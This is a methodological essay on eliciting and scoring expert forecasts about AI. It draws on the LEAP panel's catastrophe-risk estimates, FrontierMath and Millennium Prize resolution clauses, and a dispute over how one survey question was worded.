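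Narrower bins can change measured uncertainty even when beliefs stay the same, because analysts often treat all of a bin's probability as if it were at the midpoint. If a forecaster assigns 50% probability to the 0–2% bin and 50% to the 2–4% bin, the midpoints are 1% and 3%, and the standard deviation is 1 percentage point. If the organizers split each bin in half and the forecaster assigns 25% to each of the four new bins, the standard deviation rises to 1.12 points. Panelists may also treat the ranges as a hint about which outcomes the organizers consider plausible.

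When the organizers change the bins, they should split old ones without moving the existing boundaries. If they divide "below −3%" into "−6% to −3%" and "below −6%", researchers can add the two probabilities together and continue the old series.

The bins on a survey form can quickly become too low for AI outcomes. Reported US cybercrime losses rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. A form designed in 2022 with a top bin of "$20 billion or more" would have needed new ranges by 2025.

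Rounding is another weakness. Many people give probabilities in multiples of 5%, so a panelist who thinks an outer bin has a 1% chance will probably enter 0% or 5%. Rounding hardly matters in the middle of the distribution, but here it either rules out a rare outcome or overstates its probability fivefold.

### Quantiles and the curves fitted to them

For many numerical questions, LEAP asks for the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. A panelist's 25th percentile is the value they think the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below. When LEAP asked what share of US working hours generative AI would assist in 2030, the median expert's 25th percentile was 9%, half the central forecast of 18%.

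When panelists enter their own numbers, the organizers don't have to guess the plausible range in advance, and the answers can get larger as the world changes. In LEAP's ninth wave, the median expert predicted cybercrime losses of $70 billion for 2031 if AI progress is rapid, with a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more.

Quantiles are harder to explain than bins, partly because "25th percentile" can describe either one person's uncertainty or the spread between people. Some of the charts that Murphy and colleagues published show the spread between people. In these charts, the 25th percentile is the value that a quarter of the experts' median forecasts fell below. The form should avoid the term and ask for "a figure with a one-in-four chance that the outcome will be lower". The software should also reject a 25th percentile that is higher than the median.

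Three quantiles don't specify a complete distribution, so LEAP's organizers fit a beta or gamma distribution to them. The beta suits shares because it runs from 0% to 100%, and the gamma suits quantities such as dollars because it has no upper limit.

Suppose an expert gives 11%, 18% and 27% as the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles for a share. A computer can fit a beta distribution to these answers by adjusting the two parameters that set the curve's shape, a and b, until the curve's percentiles are as close as possible to the answers. Here a = 2 and b = 8 match all three to within half a percentage point. The fitted curve puts a 2% chance on a share above 50% and a 0.04% chance on one above 70%.

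The expert never gave those last two figures. Another curve, in which the logarithm of the odds follows a normal distribution, fits her three answers almost as well, but it puts a 3% chance on a share above 50% and 0.18% on one above 70%. The two curves give nearly the same probabilities in the middle of the range but differ more than fourfold in the far tail. The expert could believe high shares are more likely than either curve implies. She reported only a 25% chance of a share above 27%, and half of that probability could be for shares above 80%.

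A panel interested in the middle of the distribution can accept this, but a panel on risk should also ask for the 5th and 95th percentiles, or for the probability of crossing a specific threshold, such as cybercrime losses above $200 billion. The threshold question is usually better because its answer is the probability that policymakers need.

### Separating uncertainty from disagreement

A wide spread in a panel's combined forecast can mean that each expert is unsure or that confident experts disagree. More debate might help settle a disagreement, but it can't do much about an outcome that nobody can predict.

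To separate the two, first combine everyone's distributions with equal weight. This is the same as picking an expert at random and then drawing an outcome X from that expert's distribution. If this expert's mean is m and the average of all the experts' means is M, the distance of the outcome from M has two parts:

X − M = (X − m) + (m − M)

Squaring gives (X − m)², (m − M)² and a cross term, 2(X − m)(m − M). The cross term averages zero because each expert's outcomes average out to that expert's mean. This leaves:

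total variance = average individual variance + variance of individual means

If two experts predict means of 20 and 40, each with a standard deviation of 10, their individual variances are both 100. Their means are each 10 away from the overall mean of 30, so the variance of the means is also 100. The total variance is 200, half from uncertainty and half from disagreement. If the means were 20 and 60, disagreement would contribute 400 of a total of 500.

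The ECB breaks down its panel's uncertainty in the same way. In LEAP's first three waves, experts' own uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variation and disagreement between experts for 51%, averaged over the questions that let panelists express uncertainty. In one case of wide disagreement, the top quarter of experts predicted that drugs discovered with AI would bring in more than half of the 2040 revenue from newly approved US drugs, while the bottom quarter predicted less than 10%.

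Clements and colleagues note that economists often use disagreement as a substitute for uncertainty when a survey has collected only point forecasts. Doing this in LEAP would miss about 49% of the variance and make the combined forecast's standard deviation nearly 30% too small. The 49% is approximate because it depends on the fitted curves, and curves with heavier tails would raise it.

Asking experts about specific scenarios can help show why they disagree. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they differ on what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they differ on the pace of AI progress. For example, two economists might both give rapid progress a 25% chance, while one expects it to bring 3% annual growth and the other 8%. Researchers who collected only overall growth forecasts would see the disagreement but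 not the reason for it.

### Whether reported distributions are wide enough

If forecasters judge their uncertainty correctly, outcomes should fall outside their 25th–75th percentile range half the time and in the outermost 10% of their distributions one time in ten. Allayioti and colleagues report that outcomes fall in the tails of the ECB panel's distributions too often. The panel reported more uncertainty after the 2008 financial crisis, and again after the pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but may still be reporting too little.

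One possible reason is that forecasters have less help with distributions than with point forecasts. In the ECB's special survey, respondents based over 75% of their distributions essentially on judgment, compared with 40% of their point forecasts. For distributions four to five years ahead, the share was 85%. About two-thirds of respondents regularly checked the accuracy of their point forecasts. Judgment isn't necessarily worse than a model, but people need feedback to learn how wide their distributions should be.

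A second reason may be that forecasters treat their assumptions as more certain than they are. Errors in assumptions about oil prices, interest rates, exchange rates and wages account for about 80% of the error in inflation forecasts one year ahead, according to Allayioti and colleagues. Forecasters disagree little about these assumptions compared with how much the actual figures move. In the special survey, 56% took their expected oil price from futures markets. A forecaster who builds a whole distribution around one oil-price path may leave out the chance that the path is wrong.

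AI experts have even less feedback, and their hidden assumptions may be bigger. A forecast of AI adoption might assume that chip supplies continue, that no major government bans the technology and that investors keep paying for it. A short prompt on the form after the first answer would be useful: "Describe one way the outcome could be above your range and one way it could be below." Panelists could then revise their numbers. The organizers could show the prompt to a random half of the panel to test whether it widens the distributions.

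Once enough short-range questions have resolved, the organizers can estimate how much wider the experts' ranges should have been. Suppose the 25th–75th percentile ranges contain only 35% of outcomes instead of 50%. If errors roughly follow a normal distribution, the ranges should have been about 1.5 times as wide. But 60 resolved questions may provide much less evidence than 60 independent ones would, because one unexpectedly capable model could push a dozen results above their ranges at once. A correction based on benchmarks also may not apply to forecasts of harm in 2050. The organizers should publish any widened distribution beside the original.

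### LEAP's estimates of an AI catastrophe

The difficulties are greatest for small risks. LEAP asked about catastrophe in its ninth wave, from May 19 to June 10, 2026. By its definition, an AI-related catastrophe happens if over a tenth of the people living when a five-year period begins have died by the time it ends. Today that would be more than 800 million people. A new panel that borrows this definition should state that ordinary deaths don't count, because about 60 million people die every year, which adds up to nearly 4% of the world's population over five years.

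The Forecasting Research Institute published the median expert's answers for slow and rapid AI progress and later gave the overall figures.

| Deadline | Slow AI progress | Overall | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

The institute says rapid progress raises the risk roughly fivefold, which fits the figures for 2050 and 2100. The risk by 2030 is more than 12 times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress, although the gap is less than one percentage point. This is the largest relative difference in the table, but it would be almost invisible on a chart with a linear scale from 0% to 10%.

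Converting such figures into yearly risks is a good way to check whether they are consistent. If the deadlines are the ends of those years, 0.3% by 2030 is about 1 in 1,500 per year. The rise to 2% implies about 1 in 1,200 per year from 2031 to 2050, and the rise to 5% implies about 1 in 1,600 per year for the rest of the century. So the overall medians imply a nearly constant yearly risk. Some experts may believe that, but others may have chosen three round numbers without noticing what they implied. If the form displayed the yearly rates, panelists could correct any they didn't mean.

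The scenarios allow another rough check. In LEAP's first wave, experts on average gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress 28%, leaving 49% for moderate progress. If the risk by 2030 under moderate progress is 0.28%, the geometric mean of 1% under rapid progress and 0.08% under slow progress, the overall risk is 0.23 × 1 + 0.49 × 0.28 + 0.28 × 0.08, or 0.39%. That is reasonably close to 0.3%, given that the calculation mixes averages and medians from two waves. A panelist who gave an overall risk of 0.01% but a 1% risk under rapid progress would need to reconsider, unless they thought rapid progress very unlikely.

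*Prioritizing risks from AI* reports a much higher-looking estimate from a Delphi study of 272 experts. (In a Delphi study, participants usually see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again.) The experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if current practices continued. But those outcomes could include more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, a far lower threshold than 10% of humanity.

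LEAP's question about a major harm event, defined as one causing 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, is a closer comparison. If such an event happens, the median expert sees a one-in-four chance that it happens by 2031. Multiplying this by the 62% chance that it happens by 2050 gives about 16% by 2031. The Delphi estimates are still higher overall because they cover 18 risks. If those risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. Many of the risks surely overlap, but people who judge them one at a time may not notice how high the total is. A panel that asks about separate risks should also ask for the chance that at least one occurs.

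### How medians and rounding distort small risks

The answer format can determine the headline result when most answers are below 1%. Suppose nine experts believe that the probability of a catastrophe is 0.01%, 0.03%, 0.08%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%.

| What the form accepts | Median | Mean |
|---|---:|---:|
| Any number | 0.3% | 3.0% |
| Whole percentages | 0% | 3.0% |
| Whole percentages from 1% upward | 1% | 3.6% |

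The same beliefs produce a median of 0%, 0.3% or 1%. The mean changes much less, but only because one expert's answer accounts for about three-quarters of it. If that expert put the chance of disaster at 90%, the mean would rise to 10.8% and the median would not change. Because no single figure describes a group this divided, the organizers should publish the median, the mean and the 10th, 25th, 75th and 90th percentiles of the experts' answers.

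Real experts can be at least this far apart. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project with 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned participants, all domain experts, gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The skeptics, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. If everyone held exactly their group's view, a panel of 12 skeptics and 10 concerned participants would have a median of 0.12%, and replacing two skeptics with concerned participants would raise it to 20%.

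In that project, "existential catastrophe" meant extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. Asked instead whether more than 60% of humans would die within a five-year period before 2100, the median skeptic answered 1% and the median concerned participant 32%. The skeptics' figure was eight times as high under this broader definition and the concerned participants' 1.6 times as high, so the choice of definition also affects how far apart the groups appear.

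Splitting the variance into disagreement and individual uncertainty, as in the previous two-expert example, is misleading for yes-or-no risks. A yes-or-no outcome with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p), so anyone who answers 20% adds a lot of individual uncertainty. If one expert answers 0.12% and another answers 20%, disagreement makes up only 11% of the total variance, even though the second estimate is 167 times the first. Ratios describe this kind of disagreement much better.

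Ratios can also be wrong if the organizers calculate them from medians. The median expert put the risk of a catastrophe by 2100 at 10% from any cause and 5% from AI, but these medians may come from different people. Suppose three experts put the risk from AI at 1%, 2% and 10%, and the risk from all causes at 2%, 20% and 11%. Dividing the median for AI (2%) by the median for all causes (11%) gives AI a share of 18%, but the experts' own shares are 50%, 10% and 91%, so the median share is 50%. LEAP's organizers avoided this problem by calculating each respondent's ratio first. The median share for AI was 67% under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress.

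### Asking for a small probability

A slider from 0% to 100% is a poor tool for small risks. If it is 500 pixels wide, 0.3% is one and a half pixels from the left edge. Panelists should instead type the number, either as a percentage with several decimal places or as odds such as "1 in 300". The form should then display both versions for confirmation. If someone enters 0, the form should have them specify whether they mean impossible or just very unlikely.

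Reference risks help people understand how large a probability is. Dice rolls are better for this than lightning strikes or plane crashes, because their probabilities won't change over the decades and people don't have strong feelings about them.

| Reference event | Odds | Percentage |
|---|---:|---:|
| Two dice both show six | 1 in 36 | 2.8% |
| Three dice all show six | 1 in 216 | 0.46% |
| Four dice all show six | 1 in 1,296 | 0.08% |
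| Six dice all show six | 1 in 46,656 | 0.002% |

On this scale, LEAP's median forecast is that a catastrophe by 2030 is a little less likely than rolling three sixes in a row if the pace of progress isn't specified, and about as likely as rolling four if progress is slow. The list could pull answers toward the risks it includes, so it should cover a wide range and never change without an overlap wave.

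Before choosing a format, the organizers should test both on their own panel. They could randomly assign 150 experts to a percentage box and another 150 to the odds format with reference risks. Because the answers may range from 0.001% to 50%, they should compare the logarithms of the answers. If individual answers typically differ from the average by a factor of ten, the experiment could detect a difference between formats of about 1.7 times or more. With a larger gap, readers shouldn't compare the panel's numbers with those from surveys that use the other format, though the experiment wouldn't show which format is closer to people's real beliefs.

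Asking about increasingly severe outcomes also helps catch mistakes. Panelists would estimate the chance of an AI-caused event that kills at least 50 people, at least a million, at least 10% of humanity, and everyone, all by the same date. No estimate should be higher than the one for a less severe outcome, and the software can flag any that is.

For questions about timing, the organizers can fix the year and ask for a probability, or fix the probability and ask for a year. LEAP used both formats in its ninth wave. It asked experts for the probability of catastrophe by set years, and for the years by which there would be a 25%, 50% and 75% chance that the US, UK or EU had restricted an AI system's release on safety grounds. For the restriction, the median expert gave 2028, 2030 and 2034. The two formats can give different answers. In the AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues used both to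 ask when AI would reach human level, and the fixed-year questions produced later dates. Each question in a standing panel should therefore keep one format.

For a rare event, it only makes sense to ask for probabilities by fixed years, because someone who thinks a catastrophe has a 5% chance of ever happening can't name the year by which its probability reaches 50%. For an event that is likely but not certain, the organizers can copy LEAP's question about artificial general intelligence, which asks whether it will arrive before 2100 and then, assuming it does, when. The median expert's answers, 80% and 2050, imply about a 40% chance by 2050, but a reader who saw only the date would probably assume 50%.

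The following formats would suit a panel on AI risk. Full distributions take time to give, so the organizers can limit them to the core questions and ask only for a median on less important topical questions.

| Type of question | Example | Recommended format |
|---|---|---|
| A quantity that may grow quickly | Cybercrime losses in 2031 | 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles, plus the probability of crossing one high threshold |
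| A quantity with few possible values | Number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies | A probability for each value |
| A series that already uses bins | Economic growth next year | The existing bins, which the organizers may split but not move |
| Competing scenarios | Slow, moderate or rapid AI progress | Probabilities that add up to 100%, with averages in the results because medians may not add up |
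| A fairly likely event | An AI-caused disaster with 50 deaths by 2050 | A typed percentage |
| A rare event | An AI-related catastrophe by 2030 | Typed odds or a percentage, with dice as references and the implied yearly risk on screen |
| The date of an event that may never happen | Arrival of artificial general intelligence | The probability that it happens by a final date, then 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles for the year if it does |

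## Fixing in advance how each question will be settled

Even when panelists state their forecasts precisely, the organizers eventually have to decide what happened. This involves a choice even for economic growth. Statistical offices publish a first estimate of GDP within weeks, then revise it for years as fuller surveys and tax records arrive. Each version of the figure is a *data vintage*, and how accurate a forecast looks can depend on which vintage it is compared with.

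### Choosing which official figure counts

In January 2009, the US government estimated that GDP had shrunk at an annual rate of 3.8% in the last quarter of 2008. It changed the figure to 6.2% a month later and to 8.9% in 2011. If Carla had forecast a fall of 3% and David a fall of 8%, Carla would have been closer by the first estimate and David by both later ones.

| Vintage | Official fall in GDP | Carla's error | David's error |
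|---|---:|---:|---:|
| January 2009 | 3.8% | 0.8 points | 4.2 points |
| February 2009 | 6.2% | 3.2 points | 1.8 points |
| July 2011 | 8.9% | 5.9 points | 0.9 points |

Carla ranks as the better forecaster for one month, after which David overtakes her for good. An evaluator who chooses the vintage of the data after seeing the forecasts can therefore choose the winner.

The Philadelphia Fed's Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists, which Croushore and Stark built, makes all of these comparisons possible. Its tables have a column for each vintage, going back to November 1965, and a row for each period the figures describe. A column shows the data that forecasters had at the time, while a row shows how the official figure for a single quarter changed across vintages.

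An early vintage is usually the fairer standard for scoring, because forecasters can't be expected to foresee later changes in method, such as a new base year or a new definition of investment. Later vintages are better evidence of what the economy did. A panel can name one vintage for scores and prizes, such as the figure available three months after the first release, and archive the others for researchers. It can also choose a series that is hardly revised, such as the US consumer price index, which the government normally treats as final on publication, apart from the seasonal adjustments.

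Figures about AI also get revised, as LEAP's baseline for AI-assisted working hours was. A question about 2030 should therefore specify whether the first published estimate or a later one will settle it.

### LEAP's three methods

LEAP's organizers prefer to settle a question with *ground truth*, their term for a reputable outside source or independent research that they commission. They specify the source and a fallback for each question. For the question about jobs, Murphy and colleagues will use figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. If the bureau stops publishing a figure for one occupation, they will use the closest broader category. This is a good fallback because anyone could apply it and get the same answer.

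Other fallbacks leave more room for judgment. LEAP asked what share of papers in physics, materials science and medicine would engage with AI in 2030, as measured by a repeat of an earlier study. If nobody publishes a repeat by January 31, 2031, the Forecasting Research Institute will carry out or commission one. But the original study used an unpublished list of keywords to identify the papers, so two teams could follow the published method and still count different papers.

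When no outside data exist, LEAP plans to use *dynamic resolution*. On the resolution date, panelists give their best estimate of the current value, and the organizers treat the combined estimate as the outcome. Murphy and colleagues cite 2021 work by Karger and others in which similar combined expert estimates proved accurate in hindsight. The method still needs a rule for late data. Suppose panelists estimate in January 2028 that 12% of adults use AI for companionship every day, and a good survey published in June finds 20%. The organizers should have decided years earlier whether the survey replaces the panel's estimate. A sensible rule would accept outside data for twelve months after the resolution date and then close the question.

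The third method, *intersubjective resolution*, scores forecasts by comparing them with what other panelists say, so nobody has to establish the true value. No question in LEAP's first three waves relied on it alone. The institute is running experiments to find which version best encourages accuracy while being easy for forecasters to understand.

LEAP doesn't always keep these categories apart. It asked what share of its panelists would say at the end of 2030 that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. A vote of the panel will settle this question, but LEAP labeled the method "ground truth". Anyone will be able to check the result of the vote, but the speed of AI progress will still be a matter of opinion.

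The question also describes the voters as 40% computer scientists, 10% economists, 15% people from industry and 35% policy experts. If the panel's makeup changes significantly, the institute will recruit a group with those proportions. But the 339 experts in the first three waves were about 22% computer scientists, 20% economists, 22% people from industry and 35% policy experts. The makeup may therefore have changed significantly before the first results came out, but the organizers haven't defined "significantly".

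### The FrontierMath clauses

Of LEAP's early questions, the one about FrontierMath is the best example to follow, because the organizers tried to anticipate how a benchmark could fail. They asked what the highest score by an AI model would be at the start of 2026, 2028 and 2031, counting only the three easier tiers of problems.

| Situation | What the question provides for | What it leaves open |
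|---|---|---|
| Normal case | Epoch AI reports a score, and the institute's staff confirm it | Whether a change in testing conditions matters |
| No credible report from Epoch AI | The institute decides with at least three outside experts in AI evaluation | Who chooses the experts if the institute has closed, and whether they vote |
| The problems change, other than by adding the hardest tier | The institute pays Epoch AI or a contractor to test models on the April 2025 version | What to do if the April 2025 version contains errors |
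| Nobody reports a score in the final year, for instance because models already exceed 90% | The institute decides with outside experts, as above | Whether the last reported score stands |
| Models have seen the problems in training, which raises scores substantially | The organizers may adjust or disqualify the score | How large an increase is substantial, and what replaces a disqualified score |

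The clause about changed problems works like a choice of data vintage, since it fixes the version of the test that panelists were forecasting. It already applies to Epoch AI's corrections to 42% of the problems, so it requires the institute to test models on the uncorrected version for 2028 and 2031. On some of those problems, a model could give the right answer and lose the point because the answer key is wrong. The clause keeps the target constant, but it may also prevent even a perfect model from scoring 90%. A better clause would allow corrections of outright errors and require scores on both versions.

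The contamination clause leaves the organizers the most discretion. Suppose a test has 100 problems and the best model solves 85, including all 20 that had leaked into its training data. The organizers could keep the score of 85%, remove the leaked problems and score the model on the rest (65/80, or about 81%), or disqualify the model and use the next best score of, say, 70%. All three are defensible, but a panelist whose median forecast was 72% would do very well under the third method and poorly under the first two. The organizers should choose the method when they write the question. Removing the leaked problems seems best because it uses most of the evidence.

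### The Millennium Prize question

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the solution to each of seven famous problems, the Millennium Prize Problems. By 2025, mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. LEAP (2025) asked experts for the probability that AI would solve one of these problems, or substantially assist in solving one, by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. It collected answers from 277 experts between August 18 and September 15, 2025. The median answer was 20.4% for 2030 and 60% for 2040, but for 2040 a quarter of the experts gave more than 81% and another quarter gave less than 30%.

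AI solved two of the problems within fifteen months. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can sometimes "blow up", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). About 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours. The mathematicians who coordinated them did not contribute as subject experts, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026). On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model.

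LEAP had apparently not announced a resolution by early December 2026. For a Yes, its criteria, which Murphy and colleagues print in full, require "credible reports" by the Clay Institute that AI has found a solution, or that people have found one and testify that AI helped substantially. To decide whether the help was substantial, LEAP will ask five mathematicians who specialize in the field. A majority must agree that the AI-assisted part is "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI". If there are no credible reports, the answer is No.

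The test of substantial help should be fairly easy to pass, but its wording could still cause disagreement. A specialist who thinks people would have proved the Riemann hypothesis by 2150 without AI could honestly deny that the proof needed AI. Adding "within the next ten years" to the wording would have prevented this. For Navier–Stokes, the five mathematicians may not be needed, since the agents found the solution themselves.

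Deciding what counts as a report by the Clay Institute is much harder. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) welcomed the news that the problem had "apparently been settled" and described the institute's own process as "deliberately unhurried". The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated December 4, described the announcement that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis "had been found and formally verified" as a moment of enormous historic significance, and added that the journey to rigorous human understanding would be arduous. An organizer could quote the first part of that statement to settle the question as Yes, or the second part to justify waiting.

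The Navier–Stokes result also raises the problem that a result can satisfy the wording of a question but not its intent. *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* (Howlett, 2026) explains that the proof seems eligible for the prize, but only through a controversial loophole. LEAP reasonably relies on the foundation to decide such matters, but this makes LEAP dependent on the foundation's timetable.

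#### What the prize rules add

That timetable is deliberately slow. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) requires a solution to appear in a qualifying outlet, normally a refereed mathematics journal of worldwide repute. At least two years must then pass, and mathematicians around the world must generally accept the solution. The institute only then decides whether the solution merits detailed examination by a committee of at least three people, who report "within a reasonable time".

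*Problem Solved?* (Irzyk, 2026) reports that OpenAI published its proof as a preprint on its own website. That wouldn't normally start the two-year waiting period, but the foundation can relax its conditions on publication outlets if experts advise that a solution is probably correct. Even if it counted the preprint from the day it appeared, the two years would end on September 8, 2028. For the Riemann proof, the earliest possible date is November 20, 2028. Both are too late for LEAP's 2027 date.

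A solution could qualify by the end of 2030, but the schedule is tight. A qualifying outlet would have to publish it by December 31, 2028, and publication on that date would leave the committee no time. Publication in 2027 would leave the committee at least a year. In the only precedent, about seven years passed between publication of the Poincaré proof and the foundation's announcement that it had met the conditions for the prize. With the same delay, a proof published in 2027 would qualify in 2034, in time only for LEAP's 2040 date.

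The foundation is also an awkward source for a forecasting panel. It refuses requests to recognize the status of a solution, so LEAP can't ask it for a ruling. It keeps its deliberations private for 50 years and doesn't explain its decisions to the people whose solutions it evaluates. It may also withhold a prize for a correct proof because it can't decide who deserves the credit. OpenAI has said it won't seek the prize, but that shouldn't affect LEAP's question, which requires a reported solution, not a payment.

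#### Three readings of the same criteria

LEAP's wording doesn't specify whether the foundation's prize rules apply or whether its report must come before the forecast date, so at least three readings are possible.

| Reading | End of 2027 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Any statement by the foundation that a solution exists is enough | Arguably Yes already | Arguably Yes already |
| The foundation must accept a solution under its prize rules by the date | No | Yes only if publication and review go quickly |
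| AI must solve the problem by the date, and the foundation may confirm it later | Probably Yes, but perhaps not settled until the 2030s | Probably Yes, with the same delay |

Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and LEAP coauthor, used the strict reading. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he explains that the two-year rule let him go as low as 2% for 2027. He gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. His work was careful, and he may well be proved right about 2027. But if the organizers adopt either of the other readings, his 2% will be one of the worst forecasts on the panel, although his forecasts for 2030 and 2040 were more accurate than the median.

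Mayland suspected that the fine print had also lowered other people's forecasts for 2030. If so, the median of 20.4% mixes beliefs about mathematics with beliefs about a foundation's procedures. One panelist might see a 50% chance that AI solves a problem in time and a 40% chance that the foundation then accepts the solution by 2030. Another might ignore the foundation and see a 20% chance that AI succeeds. Both would answer 20%, but the first is far more optimistic about AI, which is what most readers want to know about.

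Two questions would have separated these beliefs, one about when a correct proof will exist and one about when the foundation will recognize it. Independent experts or a computer check could settle the first within months. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), on a public forecasting platform, requires an AI system "operating independently" and publication in a peer-reviewed journal, rather than recognition by the foundation. By that standard, the Riemann proof might never count, because Alpöge worked on it too, and the Navier–Stokes proof would not count until a journal published it.

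The third reading in the table fits the words of LEAP's question best, because the dates are attached to AI solving the problem. However, the institute published an interview in which Mayland gave the strict reading, and didn't correct it. The interview appeared after the survey had closed, so it can't have influenced the answers, and other panelists may have read the criteria differently. The institute should announce its reading now, well before the end of 2027. If it can't show that most panelists shared one reading, it should publish scores under each and award prizes only for dates for which all the readings give the same result.

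### The dispute over the "rapid progress" result

The organizers may struggle to say what happened on the Millennium Prize question, and they had trouble describing what the panelists had forecast on the question about slow, moderate and rapid progress. The panelists predicted what share of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, and on average they predicted that 23% would choose "rapid". In the first version of their paper, Murphy and colleagues reported this as a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario.

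A predicted share of votes is different from a probability. Suppose Elena thinks there is a 10% chance that progress will be rapid. She expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it is, and 15% to choose it even if it isn't, because people disagree about what they see. Her best prediction of the share is:

0.10 × 90% + 0.90 × 15% = 9% + 13.5% = 22.5%

She would report 22.5%, and a reader would think she considered rapid progress more than twice as likely as she does. If a is the share she expects in a rapid world and b the share she expects otherwise, her probability of rapid progress is (reported share − b) / (a − b). A reported share of 23% is therefore consistent with very different beliefs, depending on a and b.

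| Expected share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Expected share otherwise | Probability of rapid progress |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 95% | 5% | 20% |
| 90% | 15% | 11% |
| 80% | 20% | 5% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

Only someone who expects the panel to be unanimous and correct would give the same number for both. Nobody knows what panelists expected, because LEAP didn't ask them.

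Yarrow Bouchard, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the problem, and another contributor, titotal, explained it in detail in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. The institute had described three different questions. The survey asked for the share of panelists who would choose a scenario, a footnote described the answer as the probability that panelists would choose it, and the main text presented it as the probability of the scenario itself. titotal argues that if the people who wrote the question could confuse these, many respondents probably did too. The question and its scenarios ran to three and a half pages, and nothing at the end reminded panelists what to estimate. David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, said publicly that he had misread the question.

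Even panelists who understood the question needed to know how LEAP would score it, because the scoring rule affects which answer is best. Few people will work out that effect in the middle of a survey. Suppose a panelist, Elena, thinks there is a 90% chance that the share will be 15% and a 10% chance that it will be 90%. LEAP penalizes the square of the error for this type of question, so her best answer is 22.5%. If it penalized the size of the error instead, her best answer would be 15%.

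The institute chose this design because it wanted a question it could score, and people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. Ezra Karger, one of LEAP's leaders, also argued that asking about peers can separate one person's stubborn opinion from the views of the group. Even if Bob will call progress rapid whatever happens, his prediction of what his colleagues will say is still useful. Karger added that the error had no large effect on the paper's five main findings because each rested on several pieces of evidence.

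Titotal accepted the last point but rightly did not accept that one number can separate Bob's views from his colleagues'. A panelist who predicts that half the panel will choose "rapid" may think rapid progress is 50% likely and the panel reliable, or may think the panelists will answer at random whatever happens. The institute wants a question it can score, which is a good reason to ask for the predicted share but not to leave out the probability of rapid progress.

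The institute corrected the wording in its paper and in its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, which now gives 23% as the share of panelists whom the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario. The new wording is more accurate, but it can't show which question each panelist answered. The 28% for slow progress has the same problem. This makes any comparison that treats these figures as probabilities rougher than it looks, including those with the economists' forecasts and the catastrophe estimates.

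Titotal's solution is to ask several short questions. Panelists would give their own probability for each scenario, then the probability that each will be the panel's most common choice, and then the share they expect to agree with them if a given scenario comes true. The organizers could score the answers about the panel and report the panelists' own probabilities as the experts' view. A standing panel probably needs only two of these questions, the panelist's own probability and the predicted share. Each should appear on its own screen, with the question repeated above the answer box.

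### When a question has to be dropped

Some misunderstandings are too serious to fix by rewording the results later. LEAP's organizers excluded a question about AI tools in American classrooms because panelists read it in opposing ways. The question asked for a percentage of weekly teaching hours, which is easy to misread. For example, if a teacher uses an AI tool to run a lesson for 25 pupils, some people would count the whole hour for every pupil and others would count nothing.

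LEAP could detect the problem because it asks panelists to explain their forecasts in writing. After each wave, the organizers can have two people who haven't seen the numerical forecasts read 50 explanations for every new question and note how each panelist understood it. If more than 10% understood the question in a way that would change the outcome, the organizers would withdraw it from scoring and ask a corrected version in the next wave.

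The rule for withdrawing ambiguous questions has to exist beforehand, and the organizers have to apply it before they know the outcome. Otherwise they could call a question ambiguous whenever the panel had forecast badly, making the panel's record look better than it was. Withdrawn questions should stay in the archive with their answers, and every report on accuracy should state how many were withdrawn.

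### Outcomes that nobody can settle in time

Good resolution criteria can't fix the incentives on a question about human extinction. Nobody can collect a prize after an extinction, so a panelist who wants to win should answer 0% whatever they believe. Questions about 2040 don't have this problem, but many panelists will have left the panel by then. The organizers can still ask both kinds of question, as long as they tell panelists that the answers won't be scored. LEAP did this well when it asked how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of past technologies. It told panelists that the question was "inherently subjective" and would not be resolved, and it offered ten prizes of $200 for thoughtful explanations.

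#### Nearer-term indicators

One substitute is to ask about an earlier event that should change people's minds about the later one. Suppose Farah sees a 20% chance that AI causes a disaster with at least 50 deaths by the end of 2031. If that happens, she would put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 13%. If it doesn't, she would put it at 3%. Her overall estimate should be:

0.20 × 13% + 0.80 × 3% = 2.6% + 2.4% = 5%

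In 2032, the organizers will know whether the smaller disaster happened and can score Farah's 20% forecast. If it didn't happen and she still answers 5%, either something else has raised her estimate or she hasn't updated as she said she would, and they can ask her which.

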